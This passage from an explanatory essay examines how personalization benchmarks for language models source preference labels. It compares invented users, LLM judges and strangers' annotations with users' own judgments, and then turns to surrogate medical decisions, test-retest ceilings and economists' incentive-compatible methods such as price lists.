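*R*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) = *w*₁ RM₁(*x*, *y*) + *w*₂ RM₂(*x*, *y*) + … + *w*₁₀ RM₁₀(*x*, *y*),

where the *w*'s are that user's weights. The label is whichever of eight responses gets the highest total. With just two reward models (and invented figures), suppose response A scores 5 and 1, while response B scores 2 and 6. A user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 prefers A, by 4.2 to 2.8. A user with the weights swapped prefers B, by 5.2 to 1.8.

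This method can label any response immediately, including one a system has just written. It also produces more disagreement among simulated users than the common alternative of telling a model to role-play someone, such as a retired nurse. A majority of Zollo and colleagues' simulated users agreed on the best response for about half the requests, compared with close to 90% with role-playing.

Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their simulated users behave much like people. They compare PersonalLLM to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that required systems to tell 120 breeds of dog apart. Few people need that done, but methods that did better on ImageNet also did better on practical tasks. They also compared their simulated users' answers to opinion questions with those of the US public, and got a similarity score of 0.839 out of 1, higher than any language model in an earlier study.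 That score compares whole populations. If 60% of people and 60% of simulated users answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the two populations match perfectly on that question, even if no simulated user resembles any particular person.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models leave out a user's preferences when they don't suit the task. Its ten invented users like things such as jokes, emojis or bold type, and ask a model to write to somebody on their behalf. In a letter to a US tax official, for example, bold type is acceptable but jokes are not. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the preferences it should have applied and 86% of those it should have left out, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 applied 87% of the first group and 41% of the second. When Yoon and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro to use only suitable preferences, the share it wrongly applied fell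 from 86% to 13%.

The labels in BenchPreS depend on the recipient, the task and the preference, but not on the user. If a user asks a model to call her "Rambo", the label for a letter to her insurance agent is the same whether she has never met him or has known him for 20 years. These labels record a social norm about formal letters. They are useful for finding models that would embarrass most people, but they can't show that a model has understood a particular person.

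*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026), the newest of these benchmarks, tests agents on a simulated iPhone instead of in chat. The phone has 26 apps and the records of one invented owner, Jordan Avery, including 3,051 events of past activity. A typical task, out of 130, is to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agent can work out the restaurant from past reservations, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests. A language model playing Jordan provides these details if asked.

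Each task has a rubric that separates actions, such as making a reservation, from personal details, such as making it at the right restaurant. An LLM judge marks each criterion as met or not. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 92% of the action criteria but only 69% of the personal ones, and it met every criterion on 48% of tasks. Agents seldom asked for details they couldn't otherwise know, and even the best one elicited only 44% of them. When Ning and colleagues made Claude Sonnet 5 ask its questions before starting, its success rate rose from 39% to 54%, but more than half of its questions were unnecessary.

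The judge agreed with human annotators on 96% of rubric lines (a kappa of 0.89). This is strong evidence that it applies the rubric correctly, but it can't show whether the rubric is right, because the annotators were applying the same one. In some tasks, for example, Jordan has mostly taken window seats but has chosen aisle seats in recent months, and the label is an aisle seat. That is a sensible guess, but a real Jordan might have chosen aisle seats because of a bad knee that has since healed, and might now prefer the window again.

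Labels can also come from an existing source instead of being invented by researchers or a model. *Why Bother Me Again?* takes its four users from the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*. The researchers used a language model to infer from the scripts how each character would want an assistant to behave, and checked its conclusions against the scenes it cited. Where the scripts contained no usable evidence, they filled in the preference themselves.

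They also tested whether a model could predict the labels from prior knowledge of the shows. A model predicted 53% of the preferences correctly when told who the character was. After the researchers changed the names and places, it predicted 46% correctly, barely above the 45% expected by chance. Without these changes, the benchmark would have partly measured knowledge of the shows.

### What written labels are good for

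When a label is written on the user's behalf, the evaluator knows what the preference is and where the evidence for it appears. Zhao and colleagues moved the same remark to different points in a 100-exchange conversation and found that two Claude models followed it least often when it was in the middle. Kim and colleagues found that most models did better when a preference had changed, because the evidence for the new preference came late in the history and models relied on recent conversations. In real chat logs, an evaluator would struggle to separate such effects from everything else that varies between conversations. A model might also fail on a real log because the user never revealed the preference.

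Cost is another reason to write labels on the user's behalf. Developers test systems many times while building them and can't keep bringing the same people back to judge every new response. Yoon and colleagues limited BenchPreS to ten users so that testing one model would cost about $50 at most. Privacy is also a reason, since a realistic profile includes facts about health, money and family. Yoon and colleagues invented their profiles partly for consent and reproducibility, because other researchers can download an invented person's finances and run the test again.

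Some failures can also be confirmed without a real person. In another PrefEval item, the user mentions a severe peanut allergy and later asks for restaurants in Thailand. Anyone with that allergy would want the chatbot to take it into account. Most preferences are less clear-cut, but a chatbot that overlooks an invented user's plain statement will probably overlook a real user's too.

A high score is weaker evidence, because it shows that a system can recall, infer and apply a preference that somebody deliberately included, not that a real person would like the result. Someone who finds historic hotels old-fashioned may still want to stay in one on a first visit to Rome. If preferences often form only when people face a choice, as the reversal experiments suggest, a general remark made weeks earlier can't establish what someone will want. The system may also have scored higher because its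 evidence was cleaner than any real history. Kim and colleagues expect scores to fall in more realistic conditions.

A correct answer also does not always show that the system used anything personal. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a model write two answers to each of 2,830 questions, one following a list of what that user wanted and one avoiding it. Human reviewers sent back faulty answers until every pair passed. The researchers then asked reward models and chatbots to pick the preferred answer, without telling them anything about the user.

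The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. This is better read as a high no-information baseline, since a model that knows nothing about the user can't personalize, but Ma and colleagues present it as a sign that models struggle with personalization. They attribute the accuracy to an overlap between what these users wanted and what most people want. The rejected answers were also slightly worse in general, with average helpfulness ratings between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for the preferred ones.

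### Dropping the disputed items

BenchPreS keeps an item only if three annotators independently gave it the same label. Yoon and colleagues chose this rule so that every error would be unambiguous. That is reasonable for a test of social norms, but in a test of personalization the same rule would remove the most important items.

Suppose that a share *p* of people would answer yes to an item and the rest would answer no. Three annotators picked at random all agree with probability

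*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³.

An item is less likely to be kept when people disagree about it. If 90% of people would say yes, it is kept 73% of the time, compared with 37% for a 70–30 split and 25% for an even split.

Suppose everyone agrees on 60 of 100 items and people split 70–30 on the other 40 (again, invented figures). An agent that gives everybody the majority answer would match real people 88% of the time. After the unanimity rule, about 75 items remain, and the same agent matches 99% of the labels. The agent still has no information about any individual, but few of the remaining items require it.

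In BenchPreS, the annotators were unanimous on 94.3% of the candidates, so requiring unanimity removed only 5.7%. Most of the filtering happened earlier, when Yoon and colleagues cut the list of situations from 49 to 39, leaving out those where opinions might vary with culture or personal relationships. For example, they dropped negotiating shared responsibilities with an ex-partner, where a person might well want an assistant that knows them. The three annotators also co-authored the paper. They differed in age and cultural background, but had presumably discussed what the benchmark was for.

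iPrefBench applies a similar filter to a single person. Where the evidence for one of Jordan's habits was weak or mixed, the reviewers changed the records until they showed a clear preference. Real records are often mixed. A traveller who has booked six aisle seats and five window seats may be indifferent, may choose by length of flight, or may take whatever is left, and a good agent would have to cope with all of these.

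### Strangers judging for strangers

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) tested how well personalization works on 550 conversations that 50 real people had with chatbots. They paid annotators to judge each stage of the process.

A model read the real conversations and listed facts about each user. For comparison, it did the same with conversations from PrefEval, CUPID and a third synthetic benchmark. The annotators judged an additional 22% of the facts from real conversations to be doubtful or wrong. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had inferred too much from limited evidence, such as deciding that a user "is learning French" after one request for a translation. In others, it had treated details of a task as facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience that came from a fictional cover letter.

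Next, annotators and five models decided which facts about a user should affect the answer to a new request. The models agreed strongly with one another, but their choices often differed from the annotators'. The annotators agreed with one another more than they did with the models, so ordinary disagreement between people doesn't fully explain the gap. The models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than the annotators did. An evaluator who relied on agreement among several LLM judges would therefore have been misled, because the models shared a tendency to include facts that people considered irrelevant.

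Finally, models wrote answers using facts about the user, and annotators compared them with generic answers. The annotators judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases, while LLM judges mostly rated the personalized answers higher. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on the human judgments. This worked fairly well for the first two stages, but for the third, the trained models' scores still correlated only modestly with the human ratings.

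These results cast serious doubt on benchmarks in which a language model both decides what is relevant and judges the outcome. But the annotators were strangers recruited online, who read a user's conversations and decided what would suit that person. A user might welcome a passing reference to her job that an annotator thought pointless, or find one creepy that an annotator thought charming. The 54.6% is therefore also based on third-person labels, though human ones, and the users' own labels could produce a higher or lower figure. Finding out would require asking the users themselves, and a few studies have asked people to judge answers built from their own data.

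### Circular scoring

A system can also score well by producing exactly what the judge looks for. Sawant (2026), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization*, found a clear case of this when comparing several ways of getting a model to write like each of 50 bloggers. In one method, profile extraction, a model reads some of a blogger's posts, writes a description of their style, and then writes a new post from that description.

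The LLM judge worked in much the same way. It read the blogger's posts, picked out five traits of their style, and checked how many of the five appeared in each new text. Sawant also gave it real posts by the same blogger and by other bloggers:

| Text | Average share of the five traits present |
|---|---|
| Model given no information about the blogger's style | 0.384 |
| Real posts by other bloggers | 0.390 |
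| Real posts by the blogger | 0.427 |
| Model shown five of the blogger's posts | 0.433 |
| Model shown the blogger's posts alongside other people's | 0.447 |
| Profile extraction | 0.542 |

By this measure, the model's writing matched the bloggers' style better than their own writing did. Sawant's explanation is that the method and the judge both begin by asking a language model what stands out in someone's writing. The method then exaggerates those features, and the judge gives the exaggeration a higher score. The judge and the writer were models from different companies, so the problem arose despite the usual precaution of not letting a model mark its own work.

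The five traits also changed when the judge reread the same blogger's posts. On average, fewer than two of the five stayed the same, and the overlap between lists (shared traits divided by distinct traits across both lists) was 0.22.

Sawant also measured similarity with LUAR, a program trained to recognize whether two texts have the same author. The methods' LUAR scores were almost the same, and all of them were less similar to the blogger's writing than other bloggers' writing was. The LUAR scores had almost no correlation with the LLM judge's. An evaluator would have chosen profile extraction as the best method using the judge, but concluded that no method worked using LUAR. This is a short workshop paper on one collection of blogs, and it measures style rather than preference. These can differ, since a blogger might well prefer an assistant that writes better than they do.

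The conditions for circular scoring are common in preference benchmarks, though. In PrefEval, Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the items, helped to filter them and judged the answers. It was also one of the six models tested, and its average of 99% with a reminder was the highest. That score may reflect ability rather than bias, since the researchers' manual check found few errors by the judge. Kim and colleagues looked for a related bias in CUPID, where a Claude model came first on items that another Claude model had written. They had three models each write a small set of items and found little sign that any model did better on the items it had written.

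Sawant could detect the problem because the bloggers had written real posts for the judge to score. An invented user has no real writing or choices that an evaluator could have the judge score for comparison.

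## Studies that ask the users themselves

Real users can correct wrong labels and overrule mistaken judges, but personalization researchers seldom consult them. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, searched the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs one of the main language technology conferences, for papers with "personalization" or "personalized" in the title. Of the 31 that proposed a method or a test, only two ran a study in which end users supplied the requests and judged the results. More than half relied on an LLM judge, and only ten checked that the judge was reliable.

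### Researchers rating reports written for them

Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, an agent that writes literature reviews. It infers a profile from papers that a scientist has picked. When the scientist asks a question, the agent suggests ways to adapt the review to that profile, such as adding a section on evaluation methods. It then writes the review using the suggestions the scientist accepts.

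They first tested the agent in the usual way, with an LLM judge and invented users, each built from one author's papers. When shown a user's profile, the judge chose suggestions based on that profile over generic ones 91% to 95% of the time. Five real users in an early trial liked each kind about 60% of the time. The results aren't strictly comparable, because the judge had to choose between the two kinds, while the users rated the suggestions they saw. All five users, however, preferred the personalized review to a generic one.

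For the main study, 21 computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute session. They made 1,044 judgments about their profiles, suggestions and reviews, and were satisfied 73% of the time. Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints and found nine common kinds, none of which their automatic tests had measured:

| What the user was judging | Complaint | Share of complaints about that item |
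|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Treats something true of a few papers as true of the user | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a habit of the whole field as personal | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a contrast that gets the user wrong | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Review | Too vague | 38.0% |
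| Review | Wrong style or format | 25.3% |
| Review | Ignores part of an accepted suggestion | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues tested whether LLM judges could catch these errors when told what to look for. They gave four models a definition of each error, six examples and the material the user had seen, and asked whether the user was satisfied. They paired every output that a user disliked with two that the same user liked, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. No model did significantly better than that on any of the nine errors. Some of the test sets had only about 50 examples, which is too few to detect a slight advantage but enough to detect a judge that was right 90% of the time.

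The users' ratings have weaknesses too. The sessions also served as a trial for longer paid work, and a member of the research team attended each one, so participants had some reason to be polite. Some participants also thought the review had left something out when it was there but the agent hadn't highlighted it. Anyone can check whether a review covers what the user asked for, though the user is the authority on whether they like it.

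### Answers built from people's own memories

Many chatbots now remember facts about each user and use them in later conversations. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts that produced a personal profile and a list of their recent questions. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each question, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 wrote one answer using memories retrieved from this material and another without them. Participants then said which answer they would rather receive.

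With an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the memory answer 38.7% of the time and the plain one 41.9%, and rated the two about the same in the remaining cases. When the instruction was to use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer, participants slightly preferred the memory answer, by 43.3% to 40.6%. When it was to use them wherever possible, they preferred the plain answer by 49.3% to 34.6%. Results also varied with the model. Under the ordinary instruction, participants preferred Claude's memory answers by 48.1% to 36.5%, but Gemini's plain answers by 59.5% to 30.7%.

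In one case, a user with a presentation due the next afternoon asked when to work on it. The memory answer was to work from noon to 2 p.m., because the profile listed noon as the user's most productive time. The plain answer was to work in two blocks, without exact times, and it included a question about when the deadline was. The user rated the plain answer much better, though an annotator who had read the profile might well have picked the memory answer.

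These percentages don't describe everyday use. The researchers showed each person the 15 pairs, out of about 100, in which memory had changed the answer most. They also told participants that the answers differed in how they used memory, which may have drawn their attention to it.

The researchers then tested how well various methods could predict the 291 choices in which a user had rated one answer "much better":

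| Method of predicting the user's choice | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always pick the plain answer | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 58.1% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge, with written criteria | 59.6% |
| Pick the memory answer from GPT-5.2 or Claude, and the plain one from Gemini | 64% |
| Trained model, general qualities of the answers only | 67.0% |
| Trained model, general qualities and use of memory | 72.8% |

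The 64% is not in the paper but follows from its counts for each model. The rule has an advantage because it was derived from the same 291 choices used to test it. Still, someone could apply it without reading either answer, and it beats a judge that had both answers and the user's memories.

The judge's main fault was a bias towards personalization. It chose the memory answer in 67.2% of pairs when the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation, while users chose it in 45.0%. A reward model called Skywork chose the memory answer 81.1% of the time when the memories were in its input and 19.6% when they weren't. Zhang and colleagues had found the same tendency when strangers supplied the human labels, so it doesn't depend on who supplies them.

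The trained model scores each pair on 12 features and learns how much weight to give each. The researchers tested it only on people whose choices it had not learned from. The two largest weights were for having more headings and being longer. General qualities like these were enough for 67.0% accuracy, so a fair no-information baseline for this test is closer to 67% than to 55%. The features concerning memory added about six points. The model uses the same weights for everybody, so it has learned how people in general like a chatbot to use memories and cannot adjust for whether a particular user enjoys personal touches or finds them intrusive.

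### Outsiders compared with the people they judge

Human outsiders also misjudge what people feel and like. In Li and colleagues' study of social media posts, even annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race identified, on average across emotions, only 29% of the emotion labels that writers had given their own posts. Only 38% of the labels the annotators assigned matched the writer's. Language models did better overall because they identified 50% of the writers' labels, but the labels they assigned were correct no more often than the annotators' were.

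Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025), in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*, compared users' ratings with outsiders' ratings on something closer to preference. Participants held 314 conversations with chatbots, about either their own emotional experiences or a topic from Wikipedia. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked each conversation and how similar the chatbot's style was to theirs. Three outsiders read 96 of the conversations and rated them as if they had been the user.

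The outsiders' ratings of how likeable a conversation was correlated with the users' own at only 0.14 for the emotional conversations, and at 0.35 for the Wikipedia ones (1 is perfect agreement in ranking, and 0 is none). For style, the correlations were −0.28 and 0.01. In one conversation, about preparing a tax return, the user gave the chatbot's style a 2 for similarity, while the outsiders' average was 4.33. The user began formally and the chatbot casually, and the user gradually became more casual. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user remembered having to adjust, while the outsiders noticed that the two ended up sounding alike.

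Some of this gap is noise. The outsiders agreed poorly with one another, which limits how strongly the average of their three ratings can correlate with anything else. But many researchers recruit three annotators per item, and they would get labels of about this quality.

The choice of human labels also affects how good an LLM judge appears to be. In the Wikipedia conversations, GPT-4o's style scores correlated at 0.47 with how much the outsiders liked the conversation and at 0.27 with how much the users did. A developer who validated this judge against outside annotators would overestimate how well its scores track what users liked.

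### Relatives deciding for patients

Annotators know almost nothing about the people they label, and better information might solve the problem. This can be tested in medicine, where doctors often ask a relative, called a surrogate, to decide for a patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia. The surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and two co-authors, combined 16 studies of 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described a situation, such as a coma after a stroke, and asked patients which treatments they would want. They separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment preferences with them. A more recent review, *Advance Care Planning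 in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%, ranging from 33% to 100%.

Studies disagree about whether discussing a person's wishes beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. The dementia review lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had done so were considerably more accurate, and a 1997 study in which listening to the patient talk about their values helped. But *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, reports that planning and earlier conversations generally do little for accuracy, though they make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

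Surrogates don't do clearly better than a rule that ignores the individual. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, based such a rule on American opinion surveys. It predicts that everyone will want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of regaining the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where the researchers could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Those scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates were right more often than their usual 68%.

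Surrogates can also agree with patients often while having little insight into their preferences. A separate study of decisions after a stroke, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa was only 0.18, meaning agreement was little better than chance.

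Surrogates may be inaccurate partly because they can't set their own wishes aside. The surrogates in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* believed they should follow their partner's wishes, but their own views also influenced their decisions. Some of the errors could also have arisen because partners regarded risk differently. A stranger who guesses what a traveller would pay to avoid a layover may make the same mistake and would have even less to correct it with.

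Some ethicists have proposed training a language model on a patient's emails, posts and other records to predict what that patient would choose. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the records contain evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it for themselves, with more of its context. If they don't, the model can only use what similar people want. The objection is weaker where the evidence consists of many small clues that no reader would put together. Only experiments that check predictions against a person's own answers can settle whether that person's records contain such clues about a treatment or a plane ticket.

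### A user's own standards, scored by a model

Some benchmarks get the preference from the user but leave the scoring to someone else. *ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) used three months of real conversations that two people had with AI assistants while reading and doing research. One of them co-wrote the paper. Each person marked places in their own conversations where they had revealed a lasting standard for how they want work done.

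In one case, a user corrected an assistant that had analysed a product by market share, asking it to consider who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the user asked about a different product without repeating the correction, and then had to judge whether it should apply to the new question. In benchmarks with invented users, a researcher or a model has already made this judgment, deciding, for example, that a remark about historic hotels still holds when the user asks about Rome.

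Yang and Liu collected 66 such pairs, 52 of them from one person. An AI assistant drafted the scoring criteria, the owners spot-checked them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Models that received the earlier conversation followed the user's standard better, by an average of 0.204 points on a scale from 0 to 2. They also more often cited evidence that the task's materials didn't support, in 10.1% of answers compared with 5.8% for models without the conversation. A user who demands specific evidence may be pleased with such an answer if they haven't checked it.

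The owners did not say which of the resulting answers they preferred. Two people, including the author whose preferences were in the benchmark, scored 30 answers by hand. After some calibration, they agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.72 on preferences) but less well with the judge. The benchmark therefore has first-person labels for what the user wants and when it applies, but mostly third-person labels for whether an answer provides it.

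### How high a perfect agent could score

First-person labels are not perfectly reliable either. In the memory study, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 pairs, a test-retest agreement of 68%. An evaluator needs this figure to work out the ceiling, the highest match rate possible given that people's answers vary. The ceiling is usually higher than the test-retest agreement.

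To see why, suppose a person has a settled preference in every pair but marks the wrong answer with probability *e*, independently each time. An agent that knows the settled preference matches her label whenever she marks it correctly, so the ceiling is 1 − *e*. She repeats herself if she is right both times or wrong both times, so her test-retest agreement is

*A* = (1 − *e*)² + *e*².

For an error rate below one half, this gives

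*e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1)) / 2.

With *A* = 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and *e* is 0.2, so the ceiling is 80%. The ceiling is higher than 68% because a mistake on either occasion can make her two answers differ, while a perfect agent is compared with only one of her answers.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair. At the other extreme, she might always give the same answer on 36% of the pairs and toss a coin on the remaining 64%. She would then repeat herself on the 36% and on half of the rest, which again makes 68%. But no agent can predict a coin toss, so the best it could do is also 68%. Anything between these extremes gives a ceiling between the two figures:

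| Strength of the first answer | Repeats | Same answer | Ceiling if mistakes are equally likely on every pair | Ceiling if some pairs are fixed and the rest are coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% | 71% | 59% |
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% | 85% | 74% |
| All | 75 | 68.0% | 80% | 68% |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its trained model's 72.8% accuracy as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people repeat their own answers. If people are inconsistent only on certain pairs, where they are in effect tossing a coin, the model has almost no room to improve. If they are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, a perfect predictor would score 85%, and the model is still 12 points short. An evaluator would have to ask each question at least four times to tell these cases apart.

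The figures are also imprecise. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 57% to 79% for agreement and 69% to 88% for the ceiling from the formula. The true uncertainty is larger, because the repeats come from only ten people, and those who agreed to return may have been more careful than the others. The researchers also chose the "much better" group using its first answers, which probably contain fewer mistakes than the second ones, so the ceiling for those labels is probably somewhat higher than 85%.

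Ties don't fit the formula. In the main study, participants rated the two answers about the same in 18% of pairs. Someone who first called one answer slightly better and later called the two equal presumably counts as inconsistent, though she hardly changed her mind. An evaluator could drop ties, as this study did when testing its predictors, but an agent would still encounter them in practice.

When people are asked the same question twice, a real change of mind looks the same as a mistake. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients made unexpected changes to their end-of-life preferences over time. Some of them presumably had good reasons, such as learning what an illness is like. Asking again sooner reduces this problem but makes it easier for people to remember and repeat their first answer, which inflates agreement.

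Test-retest agreement can't detect a mistake that people make every time. A participant who always picks the answer with more headings, without reading either, would agree with herself perfectly. The ceiling would then be 100%, and an agent could reach it by adding headings. The trained model in the memory study gave headings its largest weight. Users may like headings because they make an answer easier to follow, or users may have skimmed, and repeating the task would not show which.

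### Simulated people and normalized accuracy

Evaluators of simulated people face the same problem of inconsistent answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. The participants also answered surveys, including the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American life and opinion. A language model then used some of this material to predict each person's answers to other questions. Two weeks after first answering these questions, the participants answered them again, and 79.5% of their answers were the same.

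In the first version of the study, Park and colleagues divided each simulation's accuracy by the person's own consistency and called the result normalized accuracy. The revised version, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, mainly sets the two figures side by side. Dividing its average accuracies by 79.5% shows what the ratio can hide:

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed between the most common answer and 79.5% |
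|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| The interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |

A program that gives everybody the same answers achieves a seemingly respectable normalized accuracy of 75%. The last column avoids this problem by starting from a no-information baseline. The ratio also treats test-retest agreement as the best possible score, but a perfect predictor can exceed it. In the memory study, a predictor that reached the 85% ceiling would have a normalized accuracy of about 114%.

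Park and colleagues also use an older method, Spearman's correction, which handles this better. It divides the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. On survey questions with ordered answers, the participants' retest correlation was 0.76, so a perfect prediction of their stable views would correlate with a single set of answers at only √0.76, or 0.87. The correction raises the best simulation's correlation from 0.64 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 would be perfect.

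The simulations also had to pass a test, devised by other critics, of whether a simulation resembles the person or the model's idea of a typical respondent. A simulation with only demographic details failed because it agreed with the person 61% of the time but with a generic simulation, which had no information about anyone, 75% of the time. With the interview and surveys, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the generic simulation fell to 64%.

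These results bear on Marchegiani's objection. The interviews directly answered only about one survey question in ten, but they gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that a participant who was studying full-time probably had no supervisor at work. So a long record can contain useful evidence beyond direct answers, at least for questions about attitudes and circumstances. The short paragraphs people wrote about themselves gave the model almost no useful evidence, which is a warning to evaluators who build test users from brief profiles.

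### What unpaid answers leave out

Participants in most of these studies read something and gave their opinion of it, but did not go on to use it. For example, the user with the presentation never had to follow either schedule. Several of the scientists who tried MyScholarQA expected it to save them time, but Balepur and colleagues note that people find such benefits hard to predict. They recommend following users for longer and measuring what they do with the reviews. Participants could often explain their choices, but the experiments on choice blindness suggest that such explanations may not always be accurate.

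The answers also had no consequences for the people who gave them. Participants received the same pay whichever response they preferred, and a patient who tells a researcher that she would refuse a ventilator has not actually refused one. Economists call the difference between such answers and choices with real consequences hypothetical bias. A retest can't detect it, because a traveller who overstates what she would pay to avoid a layover may overstate it by the same amount two weeks later.

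Park and colleagues' participants did make some choices for real money, in five economic games where they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with another person. The two-hour interview had made the model much better at predicting survey answers, but it did not improve predictions of these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations given only demographic details, 0.29 for those given the interview and surveys, and 0.28 for guessing the average choice for everybody. The participants' choices were fairly stable, with a retest correlation of 0.90, so more accurate predictions could have been possible.

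## How economists elicit preferences with money at stake

Experimental economists try to prevent hypothetical bias by making a participant's payment depend on her answer. In *Experimental methods* (2026), Gneezy reviews the customs of the field and notes that its flagship journal considers only experiments that do this. The economist Vernon Smith gave the reasoning in 1976, naming three conditions for a reward to govern what people do:

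- Monotonicity: the person always wants more of the reward.
- Salience: how much she gets depends on what she does, by a rule she understands.
- Dominance: the reward matters more to her than anything else about the session, such as the effort of reading the options or a wish to please the researcher.

A flat fee lacks salience, and a bonus of two cents probably lacks dominance. Smith accepted that people often behave sensibly in simple tasks when merely asked to imagine making a profit, but he expected such imaginary values to be "weak, erratic, and easily dominated".

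Smith was mainly concerned with market experiments, where the researcher assigns the values. If a participant can exchange a token for $3, the researcher knows what the token is worth to her and can check whether she trades sensibly. Nobody assigns a traveller her dislike of layovers, so there is no correct answer to check hers against. Here the purpose of payment is to give her answer the consequences that a booking would have. A method is incentive compatible if someone who understands it, and cares only about what she ends up with, does best by answering truthfully.

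### Paying for one choice out of many

Suppose an evaluator wants to know which ticket a traveller prefers from each of 20 menus. Buying her all 20 tickets would be expensive and would change her choices, since someone who already holds a ticket to Washington for Monday has little use for a second. The usual solution is to let her make all 20 choices and then carry out one of them, drawn at random. She doesn't know which menu will count, so she has a reason to treat each as if it were the only one.

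This works if she considers each menu separately. If she treats the whole session as a single gamble, she may hedge by picking a cheap ticket from some menus and a comfortable one from others. Gneezy cites an experiment by Cox, Sadiraj and Schmidt in which people faced identical decisions under nine payment rules, and their apparent attitudes to risk differed substantially between rules.

The random draw also weakens the incentive to choose carefully. If a ticket is worth $40 less to her than the best one on the menu, picking it by mistake costs her only $2 on average, because that menu has a one in 20 chance of counting. If the evaluator also pays only one participant in ten, the average cost falls to 20 cents.

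### Price lists

A price list measures how much someone would give up for one option over another. In this invented example, the evaluator pays for the ticket, and the traveller chooses in every row between Medium, with its five-hour layover, and Long, with its 22-hour layover, plus some cash:

| Option A | Option B | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Long and $50 | Medium |
| Medium | Long and $100 | Medium |
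| Medium | Long and $150 | Medium |
| Medium | Long and $200 | Long and $200 |
| Medium | Long and $250 | Long and $250 |

The evaluator then draws one row and gives her what she chose in it. She can't raise the cash by exaggerating how much she minds the layover, because the amounts are fixed before she answers. Her switch shows that the shorter wait is worth between $150 and $200 to her. One list therefore supplies labels for many menus. If Medium costs $150 more than Long, the label is Medium, and if it costs $200 more, the label is Long.

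Charles Holt and Susan Laury popularized price lists for measuring attitudes to risk. In each row of the list, participants chose between a safer and a riskier lottery, with the chance of the larger prize rising from row to row. When all the prizes were under $4, about two-thirds of participants were cautious. Multiplying real prizes by 20, 50 or 90 made people considerably more cautious, while multiplying imaginary prizes hardly changed their choices. People evidently did not foresee how they would behave with large sums at stake.

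Some participants switch back and forth, as the traveller would by accepting $100 to take Long but refusing $150. Researchers often allow only one switch or count only the first, but both practices hide the confusion rather than remove it. Gneezy describes a comparison in which a ten-row list showed no significant difference between men and women in their willingness to take risks. When each person saw just one of the ten rows, women were clearly more cautious. Gneezy and his co-authors in that study thought the single question was more accurate because it was easier to understand. However, it is of limited use for preference labels because one row provides little information about where an individual would switch.

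### The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure

A price list narrows a participant's valuation to a range, while the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure elicits an exact figure. Suppose a mug is worth $10 to a participant. She writes down a bid, and the experimenter then draws a price, with every amount from $0 to $20 equally likely. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she buys the mug and pays the drawn price, not her bid. If her bid is lower, she buys nothing.

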